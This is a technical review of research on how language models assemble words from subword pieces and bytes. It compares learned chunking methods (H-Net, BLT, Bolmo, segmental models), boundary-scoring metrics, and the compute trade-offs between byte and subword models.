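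The middle pieces pass information along. A tokenizer can split *anticipation* into "ant", "ic", "ipa", "tion" and *participation* into "part", "ic", "ipa", "tion", so the states at "ic" and "ipa" differ only in what they have received from the first piece. When Busigin and Pinter replaced such middle states in a successful run with those from a failed one, canonicity at the last piece fell. Each position mattered for only two or three layers, starting about one layer later for each piece closer to the end of the word. Replacing all the middle states together lowered canonicity by up to 9% in three-piece words and 21% in five-piece words. For five pieces, this was 1.6 times the sum of the separate effects, so when only one middle state is replaced, the others partly make up for it.

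In all twelve models tested, attention brought in information from earlier pieces and the MLP combined it, but the number of layers this took varied. The table gives the layer at which the last piece's state first closes 80% of the gap.

| How the model represents position | Models | Two pieces | Three pieces | Four pieces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotary encoding | 6 | 1–3 | 2–5 | 5–6 |
| ALiBi | 1 | 5 | 10 | 17 |
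| Learned vector for each position | 5 | 5–10 | 8–14 | 11–17 |

Rotary encoding and ALiBi both build the distance between two tokens into attention. A model with learned position vectors has to compute from two absolute positions whether one token comes right before another, which may explain the delay, though Busigin and Pinter didn't test this. Model size and training data don't explain the difference. GPT-J and GPT-Neo use the same tokenizer and were trained on the same collection of text, but GPT-J, with rotary encoding, reaches the threshold for two-piece words at layer 1, while GPT-Neo, with learned positions, reaches it at layer 5. The two models do differ in size, so this comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of position encoding.

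A simple probe can predict early in the model whether a split will succeed. Busigin and Pinter averaged the layer 2 states of successful splits, subtracted the average for failed ones, and scored new states by how far they lie along the resulting direction. The probe's AUROC, the probability that a random success scores higher than a random failure, was 0.94 for words in isolation and 0.97 in Wikipedia sentences, compared with 0.5 for guessing. However, the probe only had to distinguish the top fifth of splits from the bottom fifth, and it would do worse on the 60% in between.

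All of these words have their own token, so they don't include the rare words and names for which detokenization probably matters most. Kaplan and colleagues' results suggest that models combine the pieces of those words in a similar way. They found that when the tokenizer itself splits a word in two, the last piece attends strongly to the first in the early layers and very little after that. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (Oskin, 2026) finds that attention keys in Mistral-7B contain traces of the four preceding tokens, at decreasing strength. Some local mixing therefore happens at every position, whether or not a word ends there.

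### Feeding a subword model single characters

A subword model's input is most like a byte model's when every word is split into letters. *Broken Tokens?* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that instruction-tuned models, which have had extra training to follow requests, kept up to 90.8% of their original performance across 20 benchmarks when their input was split into characters.

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, attribute this to the model rebuilding its usual tokens. At each character they compare the hidden state with the model's input vectors and list the five closest tokens. The recovery score for a layer is

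recovery score = (distinct original tokens that appear in any list) ÷ (distinct original tokens).

"What is natural gas?" has five original tokens: "What", "is", "natural", "gas" and "?". Its 20 characters give up to 100 guesses. If the lists include every token except "natural", the score is 80%. The question mark is already a single character, so it needs no rebuilding.

The best layer's score ranged from 51.1% to 96.8% across three models and four sets of multiple-choice questions. On ARC-Easy, the school science test, the results were:

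| | Accuracy with usual tokens (%) | Accuracy with characters (%) | Best recovery score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 96.8 | 93.3 | 96.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95.6 | 93.3 | 53.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 88.6 | 52.8 | 69.9 |

Llama recovers more words than Qwen but does far worse, so word recovery can't be all that matters. Part of the reason is that Llama recovers only about a quarter of the tokens in its early layers and most of the rest much later, perhaps too late for them to be useful. Yang and colleagues find that stronger early recovery goes with better accuracy within a model family, although larger models are better at both. Qwen may also represent words in a form that can't be detected using its input vectors, since its recovery score falls from 86% for two-character tokens to 39% for those with five or more characters.

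Counting guesses from anywhere in the text could inflate the score, so Yang and colleagues also computed a stricter score, which counts a token only if it appears in a list for one of its own characters. The scores were slightly lower, and the differences between models and layers stayed the same, so the recovered tokens are mostly in the right places. The stricter score still accepts any character of the word, so it doesn't test whether the last character matters more than the others. At "natura", the model could list "natural" by predicting the final letter, before it has read the whole word.

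### Removing the recovered word

To test whether the model uses the recovered words, Yang and colleagues removed them. For each original token *t*, they changed the hidden state *h* at all its characters, from a chosen layer to the last:

new *h* = *h* − (*h* · *w*) *w*

Here *w* is the token's output vector, which the model uses to predict that token. Accuracy fell substantially when the removal began in early layers and hardly at all when it began in late ones. Yang and colleagues conclude that the model depends on the recovered words in its early layers and no longer depends on them in later layers.

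The formula removes exactly the part of *h* that lies along *w* only if *w* has length 1, and the paper doesn't mention normalising it. Otherwise, the edit multiplies that part by 1 − |*w*|². If *h* extends 4 units in the direction of *w*, a *w* of length 0.5 leaves 3 units, while a *w* of length 2 leaves −12, which is three times as large and points the opposite way. In the second case, the edit would do more than remove a word, and the accuracy loss might reflect general damage.

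Another reason for caution is that Yang and colleagues detect words with input vectors but remove output vectors, which are separate in Qwen2.5-7B. An intervention that starts early also changes more layers than one that starts late. Yang and colleagues don't report what happens when they remove an unrelated word's vector, which would show how much of the loss is specific to the recovered word. Kaplan and colleagues included random controls, as did Busigin and Pinter, so their evidence that later computation depends on word representations is stronger.

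Another experiment blocked attention between characters of the same token. Accuracy again fell most when the blocking began early, and blocking only the first five layers was enough to lower the recovery scores. Positions after the word could still attend to every letter, but this did not fully compensate. The mask as printed in the paper also stops each character from attending to itself, which may explain some of the drop.

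One example suggests that the effect is fairly specific. When asked for the capital of France in a prompt split into single characters, the model gave "Paris" a probability of 0.9998. Blocking attention only among the letters of *France* lowered this to 0.18, with "Rome" at 0.17 and "Berlin" at 0.12. The model still answered with capitals but no longer clearly represented which country the question named.

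### When the ability appears in training

In ordinary training, nearly every text is split in the tokenizer's standard way, so it isn't obvious why a model should learn to handle other splits. *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* (Jain, Day and Can, 2026) tracks this ability through the training of OLMo-2-7B, whose developers released intermediate versions. A model with perfect retokenization symmetry would respond identically to every way of splitting the same string.

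They first gave each version of the model a passage split into tokens in an unusual way, followed by the same passage in its standard tokens, and stated in the prompt that the two were identical. For the finished model, seeing the unusual copy first reduced the loss on the standard one from 2.5 to about 0.06 nats per token (3.6 to 0.09 bits). An attention head that only finds earlier occurrences of the same token would have trouble here, because the model must use "prob" and "able" in the first copy to predict "probable" in the second. The benefit grew during pretraining, the main phase of training on large amounts of text.

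Jain and colleagues also compared hidden states at the end of programming prompts. As pretraining progressed, resplitting a prompt shifted these states less in every layer they tracked except the last, where the shift grew. Typos showed the same pattern on average, so much of the decline may reflect a general tolerance of damaged text rather than a specific ability to rebuild words.

Failures on resplit programming problems dropped once early in pretraining and again when the developers fine-tuned the model on example answers. Failures on normally split problems dropped at the same times, so the drops came partly from the model getting better at programming. Zheng and colleagues suggest another reason for the second drop. Models without fine-tuning can also interpret unusual splits, but they treat them as misspellings and continue in the same style, which ruins their answers. Fine-tuning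 may therefore teach a model to answer properly rather than to recognise new words.

Most of this work is on English. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026) tests 27 languages and finds large differences between them, so success with English splits is weak evidence of success in another language, such as Korean.

### What carries over to byte models

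These experiments show that Transformers can combine the pieces of a word at its last token and that later computation depends on the result. They also suggest looking for this process in the early layers of a byte model, because Llama2-7B combines most split words within its first few layers. The attention maps that Wang and colleagues show for BYTE-1B come from layer 24. If BYTE-1B works like Llama2-7B, those maps show it using word representations that it built many layers earlier.

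BYTE-1B may build words differently from Llama2-7B. In Llama2-7B, softmax attention in the second layer combines the tokens of a word. BYTE-1B probably has no softmax attention before its fourth layer, but its other components can combine neighbouring bytes earlier. A byte model should also not mistake the "d" in *advanced* for a new word, because it always receives the ends of words as single letters.

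The biggest difference from a byte model is that a tokenizer gave these models vectors for whole words. When Llama2-7B receives "po" and "or", it already has a vector for *poor*, and its later layers have learned to use it, so detokenization only has to connect the pieces to that vector. A byte model would have to develop both the representation and the later layers that use it. Canonicity and the recovery score can't be calculated for BYTE-1B, because both compare a hidden state with what a whole-word token provides. The words without tokens in Kaplan and colleagues' study are closer to the byte model's situation. They show that a single hidden state can represent a word missing from the vocabulary, but that model had also learned most common words as whole tokens.

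A model that switched from tokens to bytes falls between the two cases. In *One Byte, One Token*, Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2026) deleted every token longer than a byte from Qwen3.8-27B and continued training it as a flat byte model. Its loss on English fell from 4.43 bits per byte to roughly the original model's level (0.59) within 100 training steps. Its loss on Chinese fell much more slowly, to 2.02 after 100 steps and 0.90 after 2,077, compared with 0.78 for the original. Before the switch, 99.4% of Chinese characters had never reached the model as separate bytes, whereas English letters already had their own tokens.

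At the end of the first training stage, the model could not translate any of 12 English terms, such as *gradient descent*, into Chinese. But it got 11 right when Zhang and colleagues asked about them in English and required an answer in Chinese, and all 12 when a question in Chinese included the English term. After more training, it could translate all 12. Zhang and colleagues infer that the model had kept its knowledge of the concepts but lacked the link between them and their Chinese written forms. This fits the idea that detokenization connects spellings to existing representations, although they measured only the model's behaviour, not its hidden states.

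With this model, unlike BYTE-1B, researchers could compare the state at the final "r" of *poor* with the original model's state at the token "poor", and repeat the comparison as training continued. If the states became similar at the last byte but not at earlier ones, the byte model would have kept its old word representations and learned to produce them from bytes. Finding such representations at the last byte in BYTE-1B, which never had word tokens, would be stronger evidence that training on bytes alone can produce them.

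## Are the learned chunks words, morphemes or something else?

Llama2-7B has a token for *poor*, so researchers could check whether the model treats "po" plus "or" as that word. A byte model has no list of words to check against, and its chunks might match words, morphemes, a tokenizer's tokens or none of these. To find out, researchers need to locate the model's boundaries and compare them with a reference segmentation.

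### Scoring boundaries

Suppose that the reference divides *reaping* into "reap" and "ing". Precision is the share of the model's boundaries that also appear in the reference, and recall is the share of the reference boundaries that the model also has. F1, the score that Hahn and Baroni used for boundary units, combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

| Model's split | Boundaries | Correct | Precision | Recall | F1 |
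|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| reap + ing | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| rea + ping | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| re + ap + ing | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.67 |
| r + e + a + p + i + n + g | 6 | 1 | 0.17 | 1 | 0.29 |

Splitting "reaping" as rea+ping, one letter away from the true boundary, scores 0, while cutting after every letter scores 0.29. Cutting everywhere scores 2/*n* on a word of *n* letters with one true boundary, so it does better on short words.

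The score also depends on the reference. Kiegeland, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Proper Treatment of Units in Surprisal Theory* that GPT-2's tokenizer divides *don't* into "don" and "'t", while the Penn Treebank, a standard annotated corpus, divides it into "do" and "n't". Scored against each other, the two splits have an F1 of 0.

### Measurements on flat byte models

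Nobody appears to have published a boundary F1 score for how well the attention or hidden states of a flat, left-to-right byte Transformer match word or morpheme boundaries. Wang and colleagues did not calculate one for their copying maps or for the chunks in their pooling experiment.

In 2019, Al-Rfou and colleagues noticed that the errors of a 64-layer character Transformer rise sharply at the starts of words. However, as Goriely and Buttery note, the training text included spaces, and Al-Rfou and colleagues did not use the errors to segment text. *ByteSpan* (2025) builds tokenizers from runs of bytes that a byte-level model predicts well. Its tokens agreed best with morphemes when one global threshold set the boundaries, and loss and entropy worked about equally well. But the benchmark skips any word whose reference pieces are not all in the tokenizer's vocabulary, so each tokenizer is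 scored on a different set of words.

One published score does concern a flat byte model, but it is weak evidence. Zakershahrak and Ghodratnama (2025), in *H-Net++*, report an F1 of 0.523 for a ByT5 model trained on Persian, using 2,000 sentences with hand-marked morpheme boundaries. ByT5 doesn't output boundaries, and they don't explain how they obtained boundaries from it. Another score in the same comparison looks impossible. They report a recall of 27.8% for their MegaByte model, which they describe as using fixed chunks of 256 bytes. The chunks of their own model average about seven bytes, so 256 bytes should contain about 35 boundaries, and a model that places one boundary every 256 bytes could find at most about 3% of them.

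This leaves Goriely and Buttery's phoneme models as the best evidence for flat Transformers, but the result depends on how one reads boundaries from the predictions. Placing a boundary at every peak misses one in "can I help", because "I" is a single phoneme, so the boundaries before and after it fall at neighbouring positions, which can't both be peaks. It also puts a false boundary inside "fingers", where there is a very small peak.

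### Models with explicit boundaries

Models that output their boundaries are easier to score. In *What Tokens are Learned when Tokenization is Optimized Jointly with Language Modeling?*, Vemula and Krishnamurthy (2026) trained two kinds of these models in 18 languages. They used the equivalent of about 250,000 English sentences for each language, adjusted for how many bytes the language needs to express the same content.

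H-Net is a hierarchical byte model that learns where to divide text while it learns to predict it. A subword segmental model reads characters instead of bytes and considers every permitted way of dividing the text:

p(text) = sum, over all segmentations, of the product of the probabilities of the segments

Each segment's probability depends on the text before it. Suppose the model gives "reap" a probability of 0.001 and "ing" following it 0.2, but gives "rea" 0.0005 and "ping" following it 0.01. The split reap+ing contributes 0.0002 to the sum, 40 times as much as rea+ping. Training raises the sum, which favours pieces that help predict many words. Suffixes such as "ing" are good candidates because they follow many stems.

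Vemula and Krishnamurthy tested segmental models and H-Nets on MorphScore, a collection of words with marked boundaries between stems and affixes. The segmental models, with about two million parameters, scored about 0.26 in Telugu, 0.3 in Tamil, 0.5 in English, 0.63 in Hebrew and 0.65 in Hindi. The H-Nets, with about three million, scored below 0.1 in every language.

H-Net's boundaries still follow a pattern. Vemula and Krishnamurthy observe that they fall mostly at spaces. MorphScore tests only boundaries inside words, so a model that found every word perfectly and never cut inside one would score zero. H-Net's training rewards good prediction and a set degree of compression, which allows only a few cuts. The model probably does best to place them where a new word makes the text hard to predict.

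H-Net can also put several words in one chunk. In non-Latin scripts its chunks average about 17 to 18.5 characters. But Vemula and Krishnamurthy also report five or more chunks per word in Malayalam, Tamil and Telugu, which is hard to reconcile with that average. Perhaps the average counts each distinct chunk once, while short chunks make up most of the running text.

The way the compression rate is set in training can change whether a model's chunks look like words. *Adaptive Targeted Dynamic Chunking for Tokenization-Free Hierarchical Model* (2026) compares two 1.3-billion-parameter models on an example sentence. H-Net, which has a fixed compression rate, splits *checking* into "ch" and "ecking", puts "the" in the same chunk as "ecking", and cuts *model* into three pieces. The model with an adaptive rate keeps *checking* and *model* whole. One example can't show how often the two models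 differ in this way.

### What the length limit does to the scores

The segmental models could not use pieces longer than five characters, so they had to split the seven-letter word *reaping*. A single cut could fall only after the second, third, fourth or fifth letter, and a random choice would give the correct split, *reap-ing*, a quarter of the time. H-Net has no such limit and can leave the word whole, so the gap between the two kinds of model partly reflects their design.

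For longer words, the limit lowers the best possible score. If a word has *n* characters, more than five, and the reference marks one boundary,

highest possible F1 = 2 ÷ (*n*/5, rounded up).

The maximum is 1 for a word of seven characters, 0.67 for 12 and 0.5 for 16. Tamil and Telugu build long words by adding suffix after suffix, so the limit may partly explain their low scores.

The Hindi word कार्यकर्ताओं (*kāryakartāoṃ*, "workers") shows how hard these results are to interpret. The reference marks only the boundary before the plural ending. The segmental model cuts the word into *kārya* ("work"), *kartā* ("doer") and the ending, a split that Vemula and Krishnamurthy say captures its core units of meaning. The extra cut makes linguistic sense but counts as an error, so the word scores 0.67, the highest score possible under the limit. But Unicode counts vowel signs as separate characters,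 so the three pieces have five, five and two characters, and a program that cut after every fifth character would produce the same split.

*Confounding Factors in Relating Model Performance to Morphology* (2025) criticises MorphScore for ignoring boundaries between suffixes. The Hungarian *brigádokkal* ("with brigades") contains the stem *brigád*, the plural *-ok* and the ending *-kal*, but the reference marks only the boundary after the stem. A model that found both boundaries would score 0.67. The paper also argues that agreement with morphemes poorly predicts a language model's performance. Vemula and Krishnamurthy's results fit this. They used the segmental models' splits to prepare text for a BPE tokenizer, and small English models trained with it tagged parts of speech as well as models with ordinary BPE (95.09 for both).

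The segmental models' pieces matched morphemes better than BPE's did, but in several languages they matched less well than those of Morfessor, a program designed to find morphemes. In languages that form words from long strings of suffixes, the segmental models and fixed tokenizers shared only about 12% to 18% of the distinct pieces that either produced. For H-Net, the overlap with fixed tokenizers was close to zero.

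### A correct split that the model abandoned

In English, the segmental model split *reaping* into rea+ping after 2,200 training steps, but into reap+ing from step 2,950 onward. In Tamil, it split வகுத்து (*vakuttu*) into *vaku* and *ttu* after 450 steps, matching the reference, but by step 7,150 it cut the word into *va*, *kutta* and the sign for the final vowel *u*. F1 for the word fell from 1 to 0. Average F1 for Tamil also rose, to a middling level, and then declined to about 0.3.

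Vemula and Krishnamurthy conclude that the model's boundaries came to match morphemes less because this improved prediction. That is possible because the objective rewards a morpheme only while it helps predict text. A separate final *u* might help because it can follow many different pieces. The length limit may also have contributed, since *kutta* has exactly five Unicode characters. Whatever the cause, a model whose boundaries match morphemes early in training may later learn different units.

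### Conflicting results for Persian

In Persian, Zakershahrak and Ghodratnama report an F1 of 0.684 for a plain H-Net, while Vemula and Krishnamurthy's H-Net scored below 0.1. The higher-scoring model had about 80 times as many parameters and far more training text, and the tests also differed. Persian writers often put an invisible character, the zero-width non-joiner, between the parts of a word, as in *mi-ravam* ("I go"). About 89% of the documents in Zakershahrak and Ghodratnama's collection contain it. A model can find many morpheme boundaries by detecting this character, just as an English model can find words by detecting spaces.

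Their improved model, H-Net++, reached 0.738. They say the model learned this without explicit supervision, but its training loss includes a term that rewards agreement with morpheme boundaries from a rule-based analyser. Without further training, it scored 0.682 in Dari, a variety of Persian in the same script, and 0.453 in Tajik, a closely related variety in Cyrillic. Much of what it learned therefore seems to concern particular byte strings rather than the structure of the language.

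### Boundaries copied from a tokenizer

Some byte models have tokenizer-like boundaries because their developers trained them to. Bolmo, for example, is a subword model that researchers converted to bytes, with a boundary predictor that learned to reproduce the original tokenizer's cuts. Haltiuk (2026), in *Disentangling Language Modeling and Boundaries*, compares the boundaries of two models using

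boundary divergence = 1 − F1,

with one model's boundaries as the reference. It doesn't matter which, because swapping the models only exchanges precision and recall. The splits reap+ing and re+ap+ing have a divergence of 0.33. Haltiuk reports that Bolmo's boundaries barely differ from its original tokenizer's, and that divergence is clearest between models whose tokenizers come from different families, but gives no figures.

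Haltiuk's main hypothesis is that a model's boundaries and its next-byte predictions can change almost independently. This hasn't been tested yet, but two experiments are planned. One would train a Bolmo model to match another's next-byte probabilities, then check whether its boundaries had moved. The other would retrain the boundaries while holding the predictions steady. Haltiuk expects the second to be difficult because moving a boundary changes the vectors that the main layers receive. If it worked, many segmentations could support much the same predictions, and we could infer little about what prediction requires from a model's particular boundaries.

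*The Right Byte First* (Kim, 2026) reports that Bwen-8B, a conversion of the same kind from a Qwen3 model, kept at least 97.07% of the original tokenizer's boundaries in each of 18 languages. It also kept the tokenizer's faults. In many scripts, what a reader sees as one written character consists of several Unicode characters, such as a consonant and a vowel sign. Across 22 languages, the original tokenizer split 99.89% of these written characters, and Bwen-8B split 99.49%.

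### Scripts whose characters take several bytes

Kim's main experiment concerns how soon a model can know that a written character is complete. In Hindi, the vowel sign *i* belongs to the consonant before it, while the letter *ma* starts a new written character. In UTF-8, both take three bytes and differ only in the third:

| | First byte | Second byte | Third byte |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vowel sign *i* | E0 | A4 | BF |
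| Letter *ma* | E0 | A4 | AE |

Kim trained small recurrent networks to find the boundaries between written characters in 17 languages, most of them South or Southeast Asian. The error, averaged over missed boundaries and false cuts, was 8.76% when the network could see one byte ahead, 6.37% with two and 0.20% with three. Kim then encoded such characters as two UTF-16 bytes, with the more informative byte first, and the error with one byte of lookahead fell to 0.06%. It was 8.62% with the same two bytes in the opposite order, so the improvement came from the byte order and not from the shorter text.

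In a harder task, the networks had to reproduce the Qwen tokenizer's boundaries, except those that split a written character. The table gives errors per 1,000 Unicode characters.

| | UTF-8, one byte ahead | UTF-16 bytes, one byte ahead | UTF-8, whole next character |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korean | 54.4 | 14.7 | 11.1 |
| Chinese | 159.9 | 103.5 | 103.2 |
| Japanese | 118.7 | 38.8 | 35.6 |
| Thai | 76.2 | 19.8 | 19.9 |
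| Tamil | 70.2 | 1.0 | 1.2 |

Chinese remains difficult to segment even when the network is given the whole next character. It has no spaces, and the tokenizer joins characters by their frequency in its training text. In Tamil, the tokenizer splits text into such small pieces that finding its remaining boundaries is probably little harder than finding written characters.

Unlike Kim's networks, a flat byte model has no explicit lookahead. At the last byte of a Hindi consonant, it can't reliably tell whether the written character is complete, and it may need the third byte of the next character to do so. Searching only the last byte of each unit could therefore miss a summary that forms up to three bytes later. BYTE-1B's local features also cover less text in such scripts, because its longest hashed string is eight bytes, which can hold a whole English word but only two complete Hindi or Chinese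 characters. Wang and colleagues' copying test used only English, so it can't show whether the same pattern appears in these scripts.

### Is "word" a universal unit?

Comparing chunks with words assumes that a text has one correct division into words, but linguists disagree about what a word is. Korean puts spaces between units that can contain several morphemes, and Chinese readers can divide the same sentence in more than one way. Kiegeland and colleagues give the example 乒乓球拍卖完了:

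- 乒乓球 + 拍卖 + 完了, "The ping-pong ball auction is over."
- 乒乓球拍 + 卖 + 完了, "The ping-pong paddles are sold out."

The character 拍 can end the word for *paddle* or begin the word for *auction*. Each reading divides the text at two boundaries, one of which is the same in both, so a model that segmented the text according to one reading would score 0.5 against the other.

Spaces may not mark the right units even where writers use them. Goriely and Buttery point out that children may learn a predictable phrase as a single unit, and that methods based on prediction may find morphemes instead of words. Phrases and morphemes both count as errors when a segmentation is scored against words, although both can be sensible units.

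### Which description fits best?

"Predictability-based" is the best general description of the learned chunks. It explains why phoneme models reveal word boundaries in 31 languages, why the boundaries from these models sometimes fall inside words, and why a segmental model could stop producing a correct Tamil split. It also doesn't require a single definition of a word. For Bolmo and Bwen-8B, "tokenizer-like" is more accurate, because they learned their boundaries from a tokenizer.

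H-Net's chunks look like words or phrases where spaces separate words, although they change with the model's size and compression. The segmental models come closest to morphemes in Hindi and Hebrew, but the limit of five characters makes even those results uncertain.

BYTE-1B's copying maps look word-like in English, but other predictable strings could look the same. A better test would use unspaced text, such as "losangeles", where words, a tokenizer's cuts and rises in the model's own loss imply different boundaries. The researcher could compare the positions that receive the most attention with each of these three sets of boundaries, taking as many positions as the set has boundaries and calculating a separate F1 score. Repeating the test in Chinese and Thai would show whether the English result reflects something general about byte models.

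## What does building the segmentation in add, and what does it cost?

Every layer of a flat byte model processes every byte, whatever chunks the model forms. A hierarchical model runs most of its layers on one vector per chunk, so it can use a much larger network for the same amount of computation. However, those layers no longer have a separate position for each letter.

### Three ways to choose the chunks

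The Byte Latent Transformer (BLT) of Pagnoni and colleagues puts boundaries where the next byte is hard to predict. A separate small byte model computes the entropy at each position. One rule starts a chunk wherever the entropy exceeds a fixed threshold, and an alternative rule starts one wherever the entropy rises by more than a set amount from one byte to the next. In "George R.R. Martin", the entropy exceeds the threshold at both the "G" and the "e" after it, so "G" is a chunk by itself and the next chunk runs from "e" to the end of the name. A few local layers process the bytes, attention within each chunk combines them into one vector, and the large global model runs on these vectors. Each byte position in a small decoder then attends to the global model's output to help predict the next byte.

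H-Net learns its boundaries together with everything else. After a few byte-level layers, it gives each byte *t* a boundary score

*p*ₜ = ½ (1 − cos(*q*ₜ, *k*ₜ₋₁)),

where *q*ₜ and *k*ₜ₋₁ are learned projections of the states at this byte and the previous one. The score is 0 if the two vectors point the same way and 1 if they point in opposite directions. Where it reaches 0.5, H-Net starts a chunk and passes that byte's state to the main network, dropping the rest. This choice is all or nothing, so a small change to the weights usually leaves the boundaries where they were, and training gets no signal about how to improve them. H-Net therefore blends each chunk's output with the previous chunk's, using *p* as the weight, so that the loss varies smoothly with *p*. A further loss term pulls the average chunk length towards a target. Dauncey and Wattenhofer (2026), in *You Can Learn Tokenization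 End-to-End with Reinforcement Learning*, avoid the blending. Their model samples boundaries at random, and training makes the choices that improved later predictions more likely. With 100 million parameters, this worked better than earlier methods that treat boundaries as continuous.

Bolmo (Minixhofer, Murray and colleagues, 2025) copies its boundaries from the tokenizer of Olmo 3, the subword model it was converted from. Its boundary score has the same form as H-Net's but compares each byte with the next one, because a tokenizer's cuts can depend on what follows, as with "lowe" and "lower". With this one byte of lookahead, the boundary predictor agrees with the tokenizer more than 99% of the time. When the model generates text, the next byte isn't available yet, so the output vocabulary has two versions of every byte, one that ends a chunk and one that doesn't. The conversion first trains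 only the new parts on 9.8 billion tokens, then the whole model on 39.3 billion.

### How much comes from shorter sequences?

*Dynamic Chunking for End-to-End Hierarchical Sequence Modeling* compares models that read the same text and use about the same computation per byte:

| | Bytes per position in the main network | Parameters (millions) | Bits per byte | Average accuracy on seven tasks (%) |
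|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat byte Transformer | 1.0 | 210 | 0.859 | 44.1 |
| Subword Transformer | 4.6 | 760 | 0.756 | 53.3 |
| H-Net, a boundary every six bytes | 6.0 | 850 | 0.780 | 51.6 |
| H-Net, boundaries at spaces | 6.0 | 850 | 0.755 | 53.4 |
| H-Net, learned boundaries | 4.8 | 680 | 0.755 | 53.6 |
| H-Net, learned boundaries at two levels | 7.0 | 870 | 0.743 | 55.5 |

The flat byte model could have only about a quarter as many parameters as the others within the budget. Six-byte chunks, which ignore the text's content, close 0.079 of the 0.104 gap between the flat model and H-Net with learned boundaries. Moving the boundaries to spaces, with the same architecture and average chunk length, closes the remaining 0.025. In this comparison, roughly three quarters of the benefit comes from shortening the sequence and one quarter from where the boundaries fall.

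The first share is approximate because H-Net, unlike the flat Transformer, also has recurrent layers around its main network. The flat Transformer was also limited to attending to the last 1,024 bytes. With full attention and about twice the computation, it reached 0.845. The second share is more reliable because only the boundaries differ.

In English, learned boundaries brought no gain over boundaries at spaces. In Chinese, H-Net with two levels of learned chunks scored 0.703 bits per byte, against 0.748 with boundaries at space-like bytes and 0.740 for a subword Transformer. Some of that gain may come from the second level.

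In *Decoupling the Benefits of Subword Tokenization for Language Model Training*, Gigant, Peng and Quesnelle (2026) instead kept a flat byte model with 1.7 billion parameters and imitated the effects of a tokenizer one at a time. Most of the changes lasted 50,000 training steps, and then ordinary training resumed.

| Effect of a tokenizer | How they imitated it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Large input vocabulary | 70 million extra parameters for short byte strings | Small gain |
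| More text per training step | Each position receives the sum of four byte vectors | Large gain after the return to ordinary training |
| Known starts of units | A marker on the first byte of each token | Gain, even without markers at test time |
| Known ends of units | A marker on the last byte of each token | Larger gain with markers, none without |
| Distances counted in tokens | All bytes of a token share one position number | Gain while in use, little afterwards |
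| Loss averaged over tokens | The loss of each text divided by its tokens instead of its bytes | Almost no change |
| Prediction of whole tokens | The last byte of each token predicts the next token | Worse |

The gain from extra text supports using grouped training in BYTE-1B. A flat model can evidently get some of the benefit of short sequences early in training and keep it afterwards.

End markers help partly because they leak information about later bytes. If the tokenizer has a token for "dogma", an end marker on the "g" of "dog" rules that word out. Start markers can sometimes leak information too, although Gigant and colleagues hold that they don't. Suppose a vocabulary contains "Wor" and "World" but no other token that begins with "Worl". If the "l" after "Wor" has no start marker, the next byte has to be "d". Training with start markers also helped in the test without markers, where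 this leak can't occur. Information about units during training therefore seems to lead the network to better weights, which still work without it.

In small Transformers that learned addition, tokenization helped mainly by changing what the model had to predict. That explanation may not extend to language, because in the last row, predicting whole tokens made a byte model worse. The evidence is limited to one model size and a fairly short phase of training, and the smaller models of 68 million parameters gained more from a larger input vocabulary.

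### Equal size and equal computation

Wang and colleagues trained byte and subword models of many sizes and fitted their losses with the formula

loss = *E* + *A* *M*^(−α) + *B* *V*^(−β).

*M* is the number of arithmetic operations per position, which grows with the size of the model, and *V* is the number of bytes of text it reads. *E* is the loss that would remain with a model of unlimited size and unlimited text. For any total number of operations, the formula gives the best way to divide them between a larger model and more text.

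They conclude that byte models have a lower loss than subword models with the same number of parameters, but a higher loss with the same computation. Three points calculated from their fitted curves show how both can be true:

| | Parameters (millions) | Text read (billions of bytes) | Operations in training | Bits per byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subword model | 410 | 17 | 10¹⁹ | 1.07 |
| Byte model, same computation | 116 | 19 | 10¹⁹ | 1.12 |
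| Byte model, same size | 410 | 50 | 8 × 10¹⁹ | 1.01 |

When the two models are trained with the same computation on about the same amount of text, the byte model has to be much smaller. A byte model of the same size performs better after training on three times as much text with eight times as much computation. That could be a good trade if the main limit is memory, but not if it is the cost of training.

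Another experiment suggests that the extra computation explains most of the advantage at equal size. Wang and colleagues ran the stack of layers in subword models four times before each prediction, which added computation but no parameters. This closed most of the gap in bits per byte, and these models answered questions more accurately than ordinary byte models.

The main comparison also favours bytes, because the byte models have hashed embeddings and grouped training while the subword models have neither. Adding both to the subword model lowers its fitted loss at 10¹⁹ operations from 1.07 to 1.06. If one extends the original curves, byte models catch up at about 10²¹ operations, but this depends heavily on the estimate of *E*, which is 0.815 for bytes and 0.859 for subwords. With both additions, the subword estimate falls to 0.846, so byte models would catch up later.

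Limisiewicz, Pagnoni and colleagues (2026), in *Compute Optimal Tokenization*, also find that the gap narrows. Their flat character models, which are nearly the same as byte models in English, had these losses at the best size for each budget:

| Operations in training | Characters (bits per byte) | Byte-pair encoding (bits per byte) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁹ | 1.268 | 1.064 | 0.204 |
| 10²⁰ | 1.052 | 0.946 | 0.106 |
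| 2 × 10²¹ | 0.903 | 0.848 | 0.055 |

They also trained 988 BLT models with average chunk lengths from one to twelve bytes. The best length was 3.69 bytes at 10²⁰ operations and 3.33 at 2 × 10²¹. According to the formula fitted to these models, the best length would shrink to a single byte only at about 10³⁶ operations. The same formula fitted to their subword models gives 10²⁵, so neither number is a reliable forecast. At the compute budgets they tested, chunks of three or four bytes were clearly better than single bytes.

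The best chunk length seems to depend on how much information each byte contains. When Limisiewicz and colleagues doubled the length of English text by inserting meaningless bytes, the best chunk length grew from 3.71 to 6.97 bytes. In Hindi it was 8.09 bytes, so a flat byte model uses about eight positions for text that a hierarchical model handles best as one chunk. The flat model is therefore probably at a greater disadvantage in Hindi than in English.

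### The head start in bits per byte

These comparisons rely on bits per byte. Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026), in *Tokenizer Myths and Where to Find Them*, point out that this measure isn't neutral between tokenizers. An untrained model gives roughly equal probability to every entry in its vocabulary, so its score is

bits per byte = log₂(vocabulary size) ÷ (average bytes per token).

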